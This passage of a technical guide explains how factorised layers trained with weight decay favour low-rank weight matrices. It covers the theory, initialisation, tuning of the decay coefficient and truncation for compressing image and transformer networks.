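At λ = 0.4, two factors leave values of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With three factors, the cut-off rises to 1.006, just above the largest target, so the global minimum is zero everywhere. A decay coefficient that suits two factors can therefore set the whole layer to zero with three. To cut at 0.1, as two factors do with λ = 0.1, three factors need a λ of only about 0.018. The surviving values then shrink less, with a target of 0.2 ending at 0.17 instead of 0.10. Extra factors therefore remove weak directions with less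 damage to the strong ones, provided that λ is lowered as N increases.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained two 5 by 5 factors on this D by gradient descent. The singular values after 1,000 steps decreased linearly as λ increased, until they reached zero, as the formula predicts. The loss in their figure caption omits the factor of ½ needed for these thresholds. The example assumes that inputs are equally large in all directions. On real data, the loss gradient is stronger in directions where the inputs are large, so it takes more weight decay to remove those directions.

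### With three or more factors, zero is always a local minimum

Suppose each of the N factors has a small size s. Their product has size s^N, so moving away from zero can lower the data loss by at most order s^N, while the decay penalty grows like s². For N ≥ 3 and small s, the penalty far exceeds this reduction, so every small step away from zero raises the total loss. With two factors, both terms are of order s², and zero is a local minimum only if the decay coefficient λ is at least about as large as the largest singular value of the data loss's gradient with respect to the product, evaluated at zero.

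The equation for balanced factors shows how wide this trap is. Decay adds the term −Nλσ to it, and in the example it becomes

dσ/dt = Nσ^(2 − 2/N)(d − σ) − Nλσ.

So σ grows only while (d − σ)σ^(1 − 2/N) exceeds λ. For N = 2, this condition is d − σ > λ, so σ can grow from any non-zero start, however small, if its target d exceeds λ. For N = 3, the left side is (d − σ)σ^(1/3), so a small start can prevent growth. With λ = 0.1, a target of 1 and a start of 0.001, the left side is 0.0999, just below λ, and σ decays to zero instead of reaching its proper value of 0.90. With a target of 0.4, σ must start above 0.018 to grow.

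Smaller starting values gave lower rank in training without weight decay, but with decay and three or more factors, starting values that are too small can permanently erase a useful direction or a whole layer. In a plain chain of layers, a layer that outputs only zeros also cuts off the signal to every layer after it. With ordinary random starting values, the largest singular values of the product begin well above the size below which decay drives them to zero, but some of the smallest begin below it, whether or not the task needs their directions.

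Training can also get stuck keeping a direction that the global minimum removes. At λ = 0.4 and N = 3, the loss for a target of 1 has a second local minimum at σ = 0.494, where it is 0.503, compared with 0.5 at σ = 0. A run that starts from a large σ will stop at this second minimum.

### Which minima training can reach

Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the equivalence also holds for local minima, for any differentiable loss. A pair of factors is a local minimum of the decayed loss exactly when the factors are balanced and their product is a local minimum of the nuclear-norm loss among matrices whose rank is at most the inner width. Splitting a matrix into two factors and adding decay therefore creates no bad minima beyond those that the nuclear-norm loss already has.

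Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, prove that the local minima match in the same way for any number of full-width factors. They also show that, when λ is small enough, every other stationary point is a maximum or has a direction in which the loss curves downward. Gradient descent from a random start avoids such points with probability one.

The usefulness of this penalty depends on the number of factors. In matrix completion with two factors, every local minimum is also global, but with three or more there are local minima of different ranks. Wang and Jacot show that, for small λ, one of these minima lies close to a matrix of the lowest rank that fits the observed entries. Finding such a matrix is NP-hard in general, so no method should be expected to reach that minimum reliably. Adding factors brings the penalty closer to the rank but creates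 more places where training can get stuck.

### How quickly the penalty takes effect

Real runs often stop well before they reach a minimum, so it matters when the nuclear norm begins to count. Kobayashi and colleagues answer this for gradient flow. The data's contributions to the mismatch W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ cancel, as they do without decay, and what remains is

d/dt (W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ) = −2λ(W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ).

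The mismatch therefore shrinks as e^(−2λt), where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The gap between half the summed squared norms and the nuclear norm is bounded by the square root of the mismatch times the size of the factors, so it also closes exponentially as long as the factors stay bounded. They do if the loss cannot fall below some fixed value, which is usually the case. A similar bound holds for N factors, but with the N-th root of the mismatch instead of the square root, so the guaranteed rate is slower.

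Weight decay balances the factors during training, even if they start out of balance. This removes an important weakness of the theory without decay, which needed balanced starting values.

Exponential decay can still be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the mismatch takes about 23,000 steps to shrink tenfold, or some 59 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128. Halving either the learning rate or λ doubles the number of steps. The singular values that the penalty removes also shrink only exponentially, and those close to the cut-off shrink slowest, because the gradient of the data loss nearly cancels the weight decay.

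The theorem also does not guarantee that training two factors follows the same path as training one matrix with a nuclear-norm penalty. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the two can end in different local minima even though their sets of minima match.

### What changes with AdamW

Practitioners rarely use plain gradient descent. AdamW, a common optimiser for transformers, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size plus a small constant ε, and shrinks the weights in a separate step. Dividing entry by entry breaks the cancellation in the mismatch equation, so the factors are no longer guaranteed to balance exponentially fast.

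The end point also changes. If training settles at a fixed point with gradient g, every weight w satisfies λw = −g/(|g| + ε). Kobayashi and colleagues show that this reduces to g ≈ −ελw when λ|w| is far below 1. This is the fixed-point condition for an ordinary squared penalty with coefficient ελ, so the equivalence with the nuclear norm holds again, but the penalty is much weaker. For the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ and λ = 0.1, the coefficient is a negligible 10⁻⁹.

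Actual runs differ from this fixed point because gradients vary from batch to batch, and this noise keeps the denominator large even when the average gradient is small. The effective coefficient for each weight is then roughly λ times the typical size of its gradient. Because this coefficient differs from weight to weight, the penalty no longer depends on the singular values alone, and the Schatten formula becomes an approximation. The approximation still seems useful, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that stronger decay under AdamW lowered the rank of matrix products in transformers.

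Plain Adam with the penalty inside the loss is simpler to analyse because its updates stop only where the gradient of the full penalised loss is zero. It therefore has the same stationary points as gradient descent. Alkhouri and colleagues specify Adam with weight decay for their method.

### Random batches and one-way jumps

Gradient descent stops at the first local minimum it reaches, even one whose rank is too high. Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random part of the data, can escape such a minimum. Weight decay makes this possible by keeping the gradients of individual examples nonzero and different from one another, so the steps stay noisy. Without it, every example has zero gradient at a solution that fits all the data, and the noise disappears.

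Wang and Jacot analyse matrix completion with three or more factors, where each training step uses one observed entry. For each r, they define a region of nearly balanced, bounded factors whose rank is approximately r or less. For suitable small λ and learning rates, they prove that training never leaves this region once inside, so the rank can jump down but not back up. Under the same conditions, they prove that for r ≥ 1 training eventually enters the region from any starting point with probability one.

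Training can jump to a lower rank if, by chance, every entry drawn over a long stretch comes from the same r columns. Nothing then maintains the other columns, and decay shrinks them almost to zero. Training cannot return to the higher rank because decay on a tiny singular value is stronger than the gradient from the data, as in the trap at zero.

Such a run is extremely improbable. The proof guarantees a probability of at least (r/n)^T for an n by n matrix, where T is of order 1/(λη) steps and η is the learning rate. For a 512 by 512 matrix with λ = 0.0005 and η = 0.1, T is about 20,000, and the guaranteed chance of losing even one rank in that time is about 10⁻¹⁷. Jumps can come much sooner than this lower bound implies. In an experiment on a 2 by 2 matrix with three factors, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the bound is around 10⁻¹⁵ for 50 steps, yet the jump to rank one came after about 2,000 steps.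 Wang and Jacot also branched off runs with a smaller λ and learning rate to fit the data closely. Only the branches that left after the jump got the missing entry right. In another test, all five networks with four factors jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five with three factors did.

Wang and Jacot warn that the waiting time can be absurdly large. Their proof also assumes independent draws, but in practice training uses every example once per pass, which makes long one-sided runs impossible. Nor do the jumps stop at the rank the data need, since the theorem covers r = 1 and training that continues forever therefore ends at rank one or below. For layers of realistic size, I would not count on this mechanism to repair a rank that is too high, so the starting values and λ matter more.

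Galanti, Siegel, Gupte and Poggio (2024) found a different link between random batches and rank, which does not need added layers. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from a batch of b examples has rank at most b, and weight decay gradually erases the contribution of older steps. A matrix that converges is therefore mostly the sum of recent low-rank updates. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, adapt the argument to show that if the matrix converges, then after scaling to norm one it lies within δ of a matrix of rank at most b·log(δ/4)/log(1 − ηλ).

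This is compatible with the worked example, in which decay on a single matrix never lowered the rank, because the example describes the minimum for the full data set, while Galanti and colleagues' effect comes from the batches. The effect is weak at ordinary settings. With batches of 128, δ = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the bound is about 9.4 million, so it does not constrain the rank of a matrix of width 512. The result also assumes convergence, which is hard to achieve because batches with conflicting gradients keep the weights moving.

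### Networks with activation functions

Activation functions make little difference to the equivalence at minima, because it holds for any loss on the chosen matrix, and the rest of the network can be counted as part of that loss. The equivalence therefore applies separately to each factorised layer of a ReLU network. At a global minimum, training with N factors per layer and weight decay minimises the data loss plus a Schatten penalty with p = 2/N on every such layer.

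Alkhouri and colleagues show that a ReLU network needs only one decay coefficient, even when one might want a different penalty strength for each layer. Multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing another by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, because scaling ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. They use this to rescale the layers so that any positive per-layer coefficients can be replaced by their geometric mean. For two layers with coefficients 4 and 1, the common coefficient is 2, and each factor of the first layer is multiplied by √2 while each factor of the second is divided by √2.

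According to their proposition, the two problems share the same minimisers, but the proof shows that the minimisers match after rescaling. This is just as good for compression, since rescaling a layer changes neither its rank nor the ratios of its singular values. Because the minimisers differ only in scale, separate coefficients cannot shift compression from one layer to another, at least at the global minimum. The proof leaves out biases and assumes that scale can be moved freely between layers. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, generally prevent this.

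The results about training are weaker. Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, study gradient flow without weight decay in networks with a single output, assuming that the weights eventually stop changing sign. Between two linear layers, the mismatch W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ then stays constant, even if the rest of the network contains ReLUs. If the network ends in several linear layers and their norms grow without limit, each of these layers approaches rank one. With one output, the product of these layers is a single row, which has rank one anyway, so this result is more about the factors than about compression.

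Le and Jegelka also prove that for two full weight matrices with a ReLU between them, the mismatch is generally not constant, because neurons that are inactive on some examples break the cancellation. Low rank in one layer therefore does not spread to its neighbours the way it does among linear layers. This is a reason to put the extra factors inside every layer that needs compressing, instead of only at the end of the network.

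In very deep networks, ordinary weight decay may favour low rank without any added layers. Jacot (2023) considered the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can compute a given function. According to Ledent and colleagues' summary, under specific circumstances the activations of all layers approach a common rank as the network gets deeper. This "bottleneck rank" is roughly the smallest number of dimensions that can represent the data. If the inputs to a layer occupy only r dimensions, a matrix of rank r or less can replace the layer's weight matrix without changing its effect on those inputs. Depth here means the number of layers with activation functions. The theory describes solutions with a small sum of squared weights, not how training finds them.

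Experiments support this explanation. Rangamani and Unal (2026) trained eight-layer perceptrons and residual networks to predict between one and four numbers, such as a person's age or the actions of a simulated robot. In the layers nearest the output, the activations occupied about as many dimensions as there were numbers to predict. Their paper, *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, reports that weight decay was necessary for this effect. In small regression tasks, the upper layers may therefore already be highly compressible, so adding factors there would help less.

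Lowering the rank can take much longer than fitting the data, which matters when deciding how long to train. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, study grokking, where a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. They prove that in deep linear classifiers the time to reach a loss of ε can grow only like log(1/ε), while the time for the Schatten penalty to come within ε of its final value grows like a power of 1/ε. Both results depend on assumptions about the late phase of training. For ReLU networks, they extend the analysis only to periods in which the same neurons stay active on each training example, and they do not prove that such periods occur. Still, the rank could plausibly keep falling after the training loss has flattened.

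### How fast the rank falls as decay rises

Kim and colleagues measured the effect in fine-tuning, which further trains a model already trained on other data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds a trainable update, the product of two thin matrices. By the two-factor result, weight decay on these matrices penalises the nuclear norm of the update.

To find out what rank the penalty produces without a cap, they trained full-size updates with the nuclear-norm penalty itself. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base to classify sentences as positive or negative (SST-2) and a vision transformer to classify images (CIFAR-100). In both models, they tuned the query and value matrices of all 12 attention layers. The table gives the highest rank among the updates.

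| λ | SST-2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 749 | 752 |
| 0.0005 | – | 23 |
| 0.001 | 107 | 12 |
| 0.003 | – | 4 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 | – |
| 0.1 | 1 | – |

The rank falls steeply as λ increases, but at different values of λ for the two tasks, so a coefficient that works for one task is a poor guide to what will work for another. At λ = 0.001, the update for SST-2 still has rank 107, while the update for the other task has rank 12. Kim and colleagues' figure of 107 also contradicts their statement that the ranks are below the usual LoRA ranks of 4, 8 or 16 from λ = 0.001 upward.

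These are the ranks of the updates. The full weight matrices also include the original weights, so they can still have high rank. A network trained from scratch has to store everything it learns in its matrices, so its ranks may not fall as far. The table also doesn't list accuracies, and a rank of 1 is useful only if the model still performs well.

Kim and colleagues also prove that, under conditions on the curvature of the loss near a low-rank global minimum, any point where LoRA training can settle is either a global minimum or a bad solution that has full LoRA rank and is far from the global one. On SST-2, training reached a bad solution when it started from large random values, but not when it started from zero as usual. In their estimates, the curvature conditions held for ranks of 8, 16 and 32 but failed at 64, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this result for the full-width factors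 that added linear layers use.

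## Adding the layers and training the network

A sensible default is to replace each large weight matrix with two factors whose product initially equals an ordinary random weight matrix, and to multiply the factors together before applying them to the data. Training then takes about 1% longer on large image models. Weight decay needs the most careful tuning, because the setting that gives the best accuracy before truncation can work poorly for a heavily truncated network.

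### Step 1: choose the layers and expand them

Most implementations don't expand the first and last layers, because these usually hold few of the weights. In *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021) left these layers unexpanded in convolutional networks. In *SLORR*, González-Martínez and Liu (2026) did the same, and in transformers they expanded only the layers inside the blocks. Alkhouri and colleagues expanded every layer of their fully connected networks but only the attention modules of their vision transformers.

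For a fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs, Alkhouri and colleagues use N factors, one m by n and the rest n by n. These have mn + (N − 1)n² trained parameters in total, which equals the Nmn they report only if m = n. The difference is large when a layer has more inputs than outputs. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, one layer in each block has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. Using two such factors raises its parameter count from 2.4 million to 11.8 million. González-Martínez and Liu instead set the inner width to the smaller of m and n, which gives 2.9 million parameters without reducing expressive power.

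The query, key and value matrices of an attention layer can be expanded like any other matrix. Some software stores all three as one tall matrix, which is 2,304 by 768 in ViT-B/16. If the combined matrix has rank r, the queries, keys and values all depend on the same r directions of the input, whereas separate matrices could each depend on different directions. González-Martínez and Liu kept the combined matrix, as the original LoRITa code does, and did not test separate ones.

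### Convolutions: unfold the kernel or stack layers

A convolution computes each output pixel from a small patch of the input, so it is a linear layer applied to every patch. A k by k convolution with c input and m output channels has k²cm weights. Alkhouri and colleagues unfold these weights into a k²c by m matrix and factor it. A 3 by 3 convolution from 64 to 128 channels becomes a 576 by 128 matrix with 73,728 weights, and a second factor of 128 by 128 adds 22% to that number.

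Khodak and colleagues unfold the same kernel into a 384 by 192 matrix, with one spatial dimension on each side. A low-rank version of that matrix corresponds to two one-dimensional convolutions, one along each image axis. The two unfoldings have the same sum of squared entries but different singular values. Training and truncation must therefore use the same unfolding, or weight decay will lower the rank of one matrix while truncation is applied to the other.

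Guo, Alvarez and Salzmann (2020), in *ExpandNets*, stack actual convolutions instead. Their aim was to train small networks to higher accuracy, not to lower the rank. They propose three schemes, in which an expansion rate e sets how much wider the intermediate layers are:

- Expand-CL replaces a k by k convolution with three convolutions. A 1 by 1 convolution widens the c input channels to ec, a k by k convolution takes these to em channels, and another 1 by 1 convolution reduces them to m.
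- Expand-CK is for kernels larger than 3 by 3 and replaces one with a stack of (k − 1)/2 convolutions of size 3 by 3. Each additional layer extends the patch by one pixel on every side, so two layers cover 5 by 5 pixels and three cover 7 by 7.
- Expand-FC replaces a fully connected layer with several. Guo and colleagues found that expanding the convolutions mattered more.

All three contract exactly. In Expand-CL, for instance, the final kernel at each of the k² positions is the product of three matrices: the last 1 by 1 layer, the middle kernel at that position and the first 1 by 1 layer. Training is much more demanding than with unfolding. At e = 4, Expand-CL gives the example convolution 1.26 million weights, 17 times the original number.

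A narrow stack can also lose expressive power. With one channel throughout, two 3 by 3 kernels contain 18 numbers, so they cannot produce every 5 by 5 kernel, which has 25. Four intermediate channels are enough to remove this limit.

*DO-Conv* (2020), a related method, multiplies the kernel along its spatial axes. The paper notes that Guo and colleagues showed a benefit only for compact networks, which are far less accurate than mainstream ones.

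Unfolding is the better choice for compression because weight decay on the factors then amounts to a Schatten penalty on the same matrix that will later be truncated. This equivalence does not hold for Expand-CL, where all k² kernel positions share the two outer matrices.

*Boosting Pruned Networks with Linear Over-parameterization* (2022) gives two practical rules for stacks. First, only the first layer should pad the image border with zeros. If later layers also pad, their zeros replace values just outside the border that the contracted convolution would have used, so the contracted layer gives different outputs near the border. Second, layers expanded from a depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately, must keep the original grouping of channels, since mixing channels would contract to a larger layer. There is little reason to expand depthwise layers for compression, because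 each channel has a single filter, which unfolds to a matrix with one row.

### Step 2: choose the number of factors

Alkhouri and colleagues find that N = 3 is usually enough for near-optimal results with a manageable amount of computation, and warn that more factors lengthen training and make the optimisation problem more nonlinear. Their experiments stop at N = 3, so they do not show how much a fourth factor would add.

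Training with the Adam optimiser stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. In 32-bit precision that is 16 bytes, so a 512 by 512 layer takes 4.2 MB of memory with one matrix, 8.4 MB with two and 12.6 MB with three. Each added matrix also requires another matrix multiplication in every training step.

The effect on optimisation is harder to predict. With three or more factors, the weights can get trapped at zero, the decay coefficient must be lower, and accuracy can fall slightly. Alkhouri and colleagues' fully connected networks reached 98.3% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits with one matrix per layer and 97.7% with three, although the vision transformers showed no consistent drop.

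González-Martínez and Liu used N = 2 throughout. They give two reasons: Alkhouri and colleagues reported small gains from N = 3 on ImageNet (about 1.3 million training images), and there is no obvious way to initialize three factors from a given matrix. Two factors are the safer first choice. A third is worth trying if the network is trained from scratch and there is time for a separate search over weight decay.

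### Step 3: set the starting values

Random starting weights must keep the signal at roughly the same size from layer to layer. He initialisation, a common rule for ReLU networks, gives each entry of an n by n matrix a variance of 2/n. The matrix then doubles the squared length of its input on average, and the ReLU after it removes about half. A layer with three factors doubles the squared length three times but has only one ReLU, so the squared length grows about fourfold. Over ten layers it grows by a factor of about 4¹⁰, which makes the output about 1,000 times too long.

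The default initialisation for linear layers in PyTorch, a widely used software library, has the opposite problem and shrinks the signal. It gives the weights a variance of 1/(3n), so every extra factor divides the squared length by three. With three factors in each of ten layers, the output is about 59,000 times smaller than in the ordinary network. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signal, hide both problems in the forward pass.

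Initializing the extra factors with variance 1/n preserves the average length of a vector, but the singular values still spread out as more matrices are multiplied. The largest singular value is about 2 for one large random matrix, 2.6 for a product of two, and 3.1 for a product of three.

Spectral initialisation avoids these problems. Khodak and colleagues draw W as for an ordinary layer, compute its singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, and initialise the two factors as U√Σ and √ΣVᵀ. For narrow factors, they keep only the r largest singular values. At full width, the product is exactly W, so the expanded network initially computes the same function as the ordinary one. The factors also start balanced, as the theory of training without weight decay assumes. For three factors, the natural extension is to give each the cube roots of the singular values.

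The evidence that spectral initialisation improves accuracy is mixed. Khodak and colleagues trained a ResNet32 with doubled width on the image dataset CIFAR-100, using narrow factors that left it with 10% of its parameters. It reached 72.7% accuracy with ordinary starting values and 71.7% with spectral initialisation. In the same test on VGG19, spectral initialisation raised accuracy from 62.3% to 63.8%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. A better reason to use spectral initialisation is that settings tuned for the ordinary network remain a reasonable starting point. For their full-width factors, Khodak and colleagues instead gave the two outer factors default random values and set the middle one, if there was one, to the identity matrix.

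### Frobenius decay and why compression should not use it

Khodak and colleagues also replace the separate penalties on the factors U and V with Frobenius decay. This adds (λ/2)‖UVᵀ‖² to the loss, as weight decay on the original matrix would.

In the narrow ResNet32, Frobenius decay alone gave 71.9%, below the 72.7% of plain training, but together with spectral initialisation it gave 74.4%, against 75.4% for the full-size network. VGG19 gained from each change separately and reached 65.6% with both, still far below its full-size 73.4%. With full-width factors, Frobenius decay was clearly better than ordinary decay. These are the results for a ResNet56 on CIFAR-100:

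| Layers during training | Trained parameters | Accuracy, ordinary decay | Accuracy, Frobenius decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 0.86 million | 70.3% | – |
| Two factors | 1.73 million | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| Three factors | 2.60 million | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| Two factors, inner width tripled | 5.17 million | 70.7% | 73.0% |

Khodak and colleagues conclude that expanded networks trained without Frobenius decay do worse than ordinary networks, but their results only partly support this. Across three network depths and two datasets, ordinary decay on the factors lowered accuracy in 12 of 18 comparisons and raised it in 6. The three-factor networks lost accuracy every time, by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, but they were trained with the ordinary network's λ, which is probably too high for three factors.

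Despite these gains, Frobenius decay is the wrong choice for compression, because it removes the pressure toward low rank that ordinary decay on the factors creates. Khodak and colleagues' own experiment provides good evidence of that pressure. While training a factored ResNet20, they compared half the summed squared norms of the factors with the nuclear norm of the product. The two stayed nearly equal throughout, for several ranks and both kinds of starting values, so in practice ordinary decay penalises the nuclear norm from early in training.

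### Step 4: choose the weight decay

Alkhouri and colleagues chose λ for test accuracy, as is usual, and not for compression. They tuned the ordinary network first and then searched the same range for the expanded one. All of these runs used Adam:

| Network and data | Learning rate | Weight decay values searched |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.01 | about 0.000005 to 0.0002 |
| VGG13 and ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 |
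| VGG13 and ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.0003 | 0.00001, 0.00005, 0.0001 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | six values from 0.00005 to 0.002 |

The search ranges for λ do not transfer between tasks. For the same two convolutional networks, the highest value searched on CIFAR-100 is a tenth of the lowest on CIFAR-10. Selecting λ on test data slightly inflates the reported accuracy, so it is better to use a separate validation set.

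González-Martínez and Liu's results show how much tuning for accuracy can cost. They trained a two-factor ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of decay, then truncated every layer to about the same fraction of its parameters. The entries are accuracies in per cent:

| Weight decay | Not truncated | 81% kept | 62% kept | 42% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix, 0.01 | 66.2 | 25.7 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
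| Two factors, 0.0001 | 67.1 | 62.9 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| Two factors, 0.01 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 43.1 | 2.5 |
| Two factors, 0.05 | 67.9 | 67.1 | 58.7 | 6.9 |
| Two factors, 0.3 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 23.9 |
| Two factors, 0.5 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 43.0 |
| Two factors, 1 | 60.8 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 38.1 |

A λ of 0.05 gives the highest accuracy before truncation. It is also best for a network that keeps 81% of its parameters, but 0.3 is best at 62% and 0.5 at 42%. It therefore makes sense to choose a target size first and then compare values of λ by accuracy after a trial truncation to that size.

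The table also shows that, at the same decay of 0.01, the two-factor network keeps 43.1% accuracy at the 62% size, while the network with single matrices keeps 4.4%. Lowering the decay a hundredfold barely changes this. Much of the benefit at low decay must therefore come from training on factors rather than from the decay. This fits the theory of gradient descent on products, although that theory does not cover the optimiser used here.

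That optimiser was AdamW, for which we can estimate before training whether λ is large enough to have an effect. At each step, weight decay multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Over a run, decay alone shrinks the weight by a factor of about e^(−S), where S is λ times the sum of the learning rates of all steps. In the ResNet-18 runs that sum is about 76, so S is 0.008 for the smallest λ, 0.8 at 0.01, 3.8 at 0.05 and 38 at 0.5. Compressibility starts to improve clearly between λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.05, where S passes one.

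A short run at a low learning rate can leave S far too small. When González-Martínez and Liu continued training an already trained ViT-L/16, a larger vision transformer, the learning rates added up to only about 0.24. Decay values of 0.0001 and 0.001 gave the same accuracy, to the decimal, at every size.

Normalisation layers complicate the choice. The output of a normalised layer does not depend on the scale of its matrix, but the scale affects how fast the matrix changes direction. Khodak and colleagues show that the effective step size is roughly η/‖W‖², so stronger decay, which keeps W small, also acts as a higher learning rate. To test this, they trained a narrow ResNet20 without decay but rescaled its layers after each step to the norms from a run with Frobenius decay. Its loss and accuracy closely followed those of the run with decay. If a high λ makes training erratic in a network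 with normalisation layers, a lower learning rate may help as much as a lower λ.

The weight decay coefficient λ should apply only to the factors. González-Martínez and Liu use the usual coefficient for weight matrices they do not expand, and apply no decay to biases and normalisation parameters.

### Step 5: multiply the factors before applying them

González-Martínez and Liu multiply the two factors A and B together before applying them to a batch of inputs X, so they compute (AB)X. The more obvious implementation, two consecutive layers, computes A(BX), and training must then store the intermediate result BX for every input until it has computed the gradients. Both give the same outputs and gradients up to rounding, but the extra work of computing AB does not grow with the size of the batch.

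ViT-B/16 represents each image as 197 vectors, so a batch of 1,024 images contains about 202,000 vectors. For one 768 by 768 layer, storing BX for the whole batch in 16-bit precision takes 310 MB. Multiplying A by B takes 768/202,000, or 0.4%, of the arithmetic needed to apply the product to the batch. Merging A and B first takes less arithmetic than applying them one after the other whenever the number of vectors in the batch exceeds the layer's width.

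González-Martínez and Liu measured the cost of this version against ordinary training:

| Network | Training time | Extra peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.005 times | 0.13 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.007 times | 0.57 GB |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.010 times | 2.02 GB |

Most of the extra memory holds the additional weights and their optimiser values. In ViT-B/16 the second factors add about 28 million weights, which at 16 bytes each take 0.45 GB. Slow data loading can hide overhead in the time measurements, and the relative overhead is larger for small batches because merging takes the same time for any batch size. The measurements cover only N = 2. A third square factor would roughly double the merging time, but merging should still take little time at these batch sizes.

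In outline, the whole procedure for two factors is:

```
for each chosen layer, with starting weights W (m by n):
    U, s, Vt = svd(W)                 # min(m, n) singular values
    A = U · diag(sqrt(s))             # m by min(m, n)
    B = diag(sqrt(s)) · Vt            # min(m, n) by n
    train A and B in place of W; keep the bias

weight decay:
    A and B                           lambda
    unexpanded weight matrices        usual value
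    biases and normalisation          0

for each batch X:
    in each expanded layer:
        W = A · B                     # small matrices first
        X = activation(W · X + bias)
    compute the loss and gradients, then update

every few epochs:
    record the singular values of A · B
    record the accuracy after a trial truncation

after training:
    W = A · B, in 32-bit precision
```

### When training goes wrong

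The singular values of the merged matrices show most problems earlier than the accuracy does.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| All singular values of a layer fall to zero and accuracy collapses | λ is too high, or three or more factors started too small | Lower λ, use two factors, or start from the decomposition of an ordinary random matrix |
| The loss hardly moves from the first step | The product of the factors starts far too small | Use spectral initialisation |
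| The loss explodes in the first steps | Each factor has the full ReLU scaling | Use spectral initialisation, or a first epoch at a tenth of the learning rate |
| The singular values look the same as in ordinary training | The optimiser does not apply decay to the factors, or S is far below one | Check the decay settings, then raise λ or train longer |
| The singular values fall quickly but accuracy before truncation drops too | λ is too high for the target size | Lower λ until accuracy after truncation peaks |
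| The device runs out of memory | The code stores intermediate results, or the inner width is too large | Merge the factors first, set the inner width to min(m, n), then reduce the batch |

Merging does not always prevent training from running out of memory. González-Martínez and Liu had to reduce the batch size from 1,024 images to 896 to fit their two-factor ViT-L/16.

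## Truncating the trained matrices and rebuilding the layers for speed

After training, multiplying the factors together returns the network to its original size. The number of singular values then kept in each layer, its rank, determines how much storage truncation saves. Running time usually falls by less, and may not fall at all, because each layer now takes two multiplications by thin matrices instead of one by a full matrix.

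### From factors to two thin layers

For a fully connected layer with N = 2, the steps after training are:

```
W = A · B                              # m by n, in 32-bit precision
U, s, Vt = svd(W)
choose a rank r
if r · (m + n) >= m · n:
    keep W as one ordinary layer, untruncated
else:
    first  = diag(sqrt(s[:r])) · Vt[:r]     # r by n, no bias
    second = U[:, :r] · diag(sqrt(s[:r]))   # m by r, original bias
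```

González-Martínez and Liu split the singular values evenly between the two thin matrices, as here, while Andriianov and colleagues put them all into one. Both give the same product, but an even split leaves the two matrices balanced, which is convenient if training continues.

The test in the fourth line matters because truncating a layer to a rank at or above the break-even rank loses accuracy and saves nothing. In *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection*, Sundrani, Tudisco and Minervini (2025) found that restoring the full original matrix in such layers clearly improved the compressed model.

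Multiplying the two thin matrices back together also saves no storage or arithmetic, because the result, despite its low rank, is again an m by n matrix with mn stored numbers. Read literally, the last line of the algorithm in Alkhouri and colleagues produces such a matrix, since it replaces each weight matrix with a truncated matrix of full size. The full-size version is still useful for testing because it gives the same outputs as the thin layers up to rounding, so researchers can measure accuracy after a trial truncation without changing the network's code.

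### Choosing a rank for each layer

The simplest rule, which Alkhouri and colleagues call local truncation, gives every layer the same rank. It compresses layers of different shapes unequally. In ViT-B/16, a rank of 256 keeps 67% of the parameters of a 768 by 768 layer but only 42% of those of a 3,072 by 768 layer. González-Martínez and Liu use a variant that keeps about the same share of parameters in every layer.

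Their other rule sets a threshold ρ on energy, the sum of the squared singular values. Each layer keeps the fewest singular values that hold at least a fraction ρ of its energy, so the squared truncation error is at most 1 − ρ of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm. Squaring gives large singular values more weight. For example, if a matrix has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.5, the largest holds 80% of the energy. A threshold of 0.8 therefore cuts the matrix to rank one, although its effective rank is about 73.

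Andriianov and colleagues truncate each matrix to its effective rank, rounded down to a multiple of 16 and never below 16. An effective rank of 437.6, for example, becomes 432. Multiples of 16 suit the matrix units of modern graphics processors (GPUs), and changing a rank by 16 in either direction hardly changed the loss. The rule has no setting for model size, so getting a smaller model requires training again with a stronger penalty or abandoning the rule. Andriianov and colleagues do not truncate the token embeddings or the output layer, because doing so sharply reduced quality.

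Global truncation compares singular values across layers. Alkhouri and colleagues divide each layer's singular values by the largest one in that layer, then sort the results in one list for each kind of layer, such as convolutional or fully connected. They drop the smallest values from these lists until the network reaches the desired size.

The division is necessary because scaling up one layer in a ReLU network and scaling down another by the same factor can leave the output unchanged but reorder a list of undivided singular values. However, with the division, one exceptionally large singular value moves every other value in its layer down the list. The ranking also ignores storage, although keeping one singular value requires 1,536 stored numbers in a 768 by 768 layer and 3,840 in a 3,072 by 768 layer.

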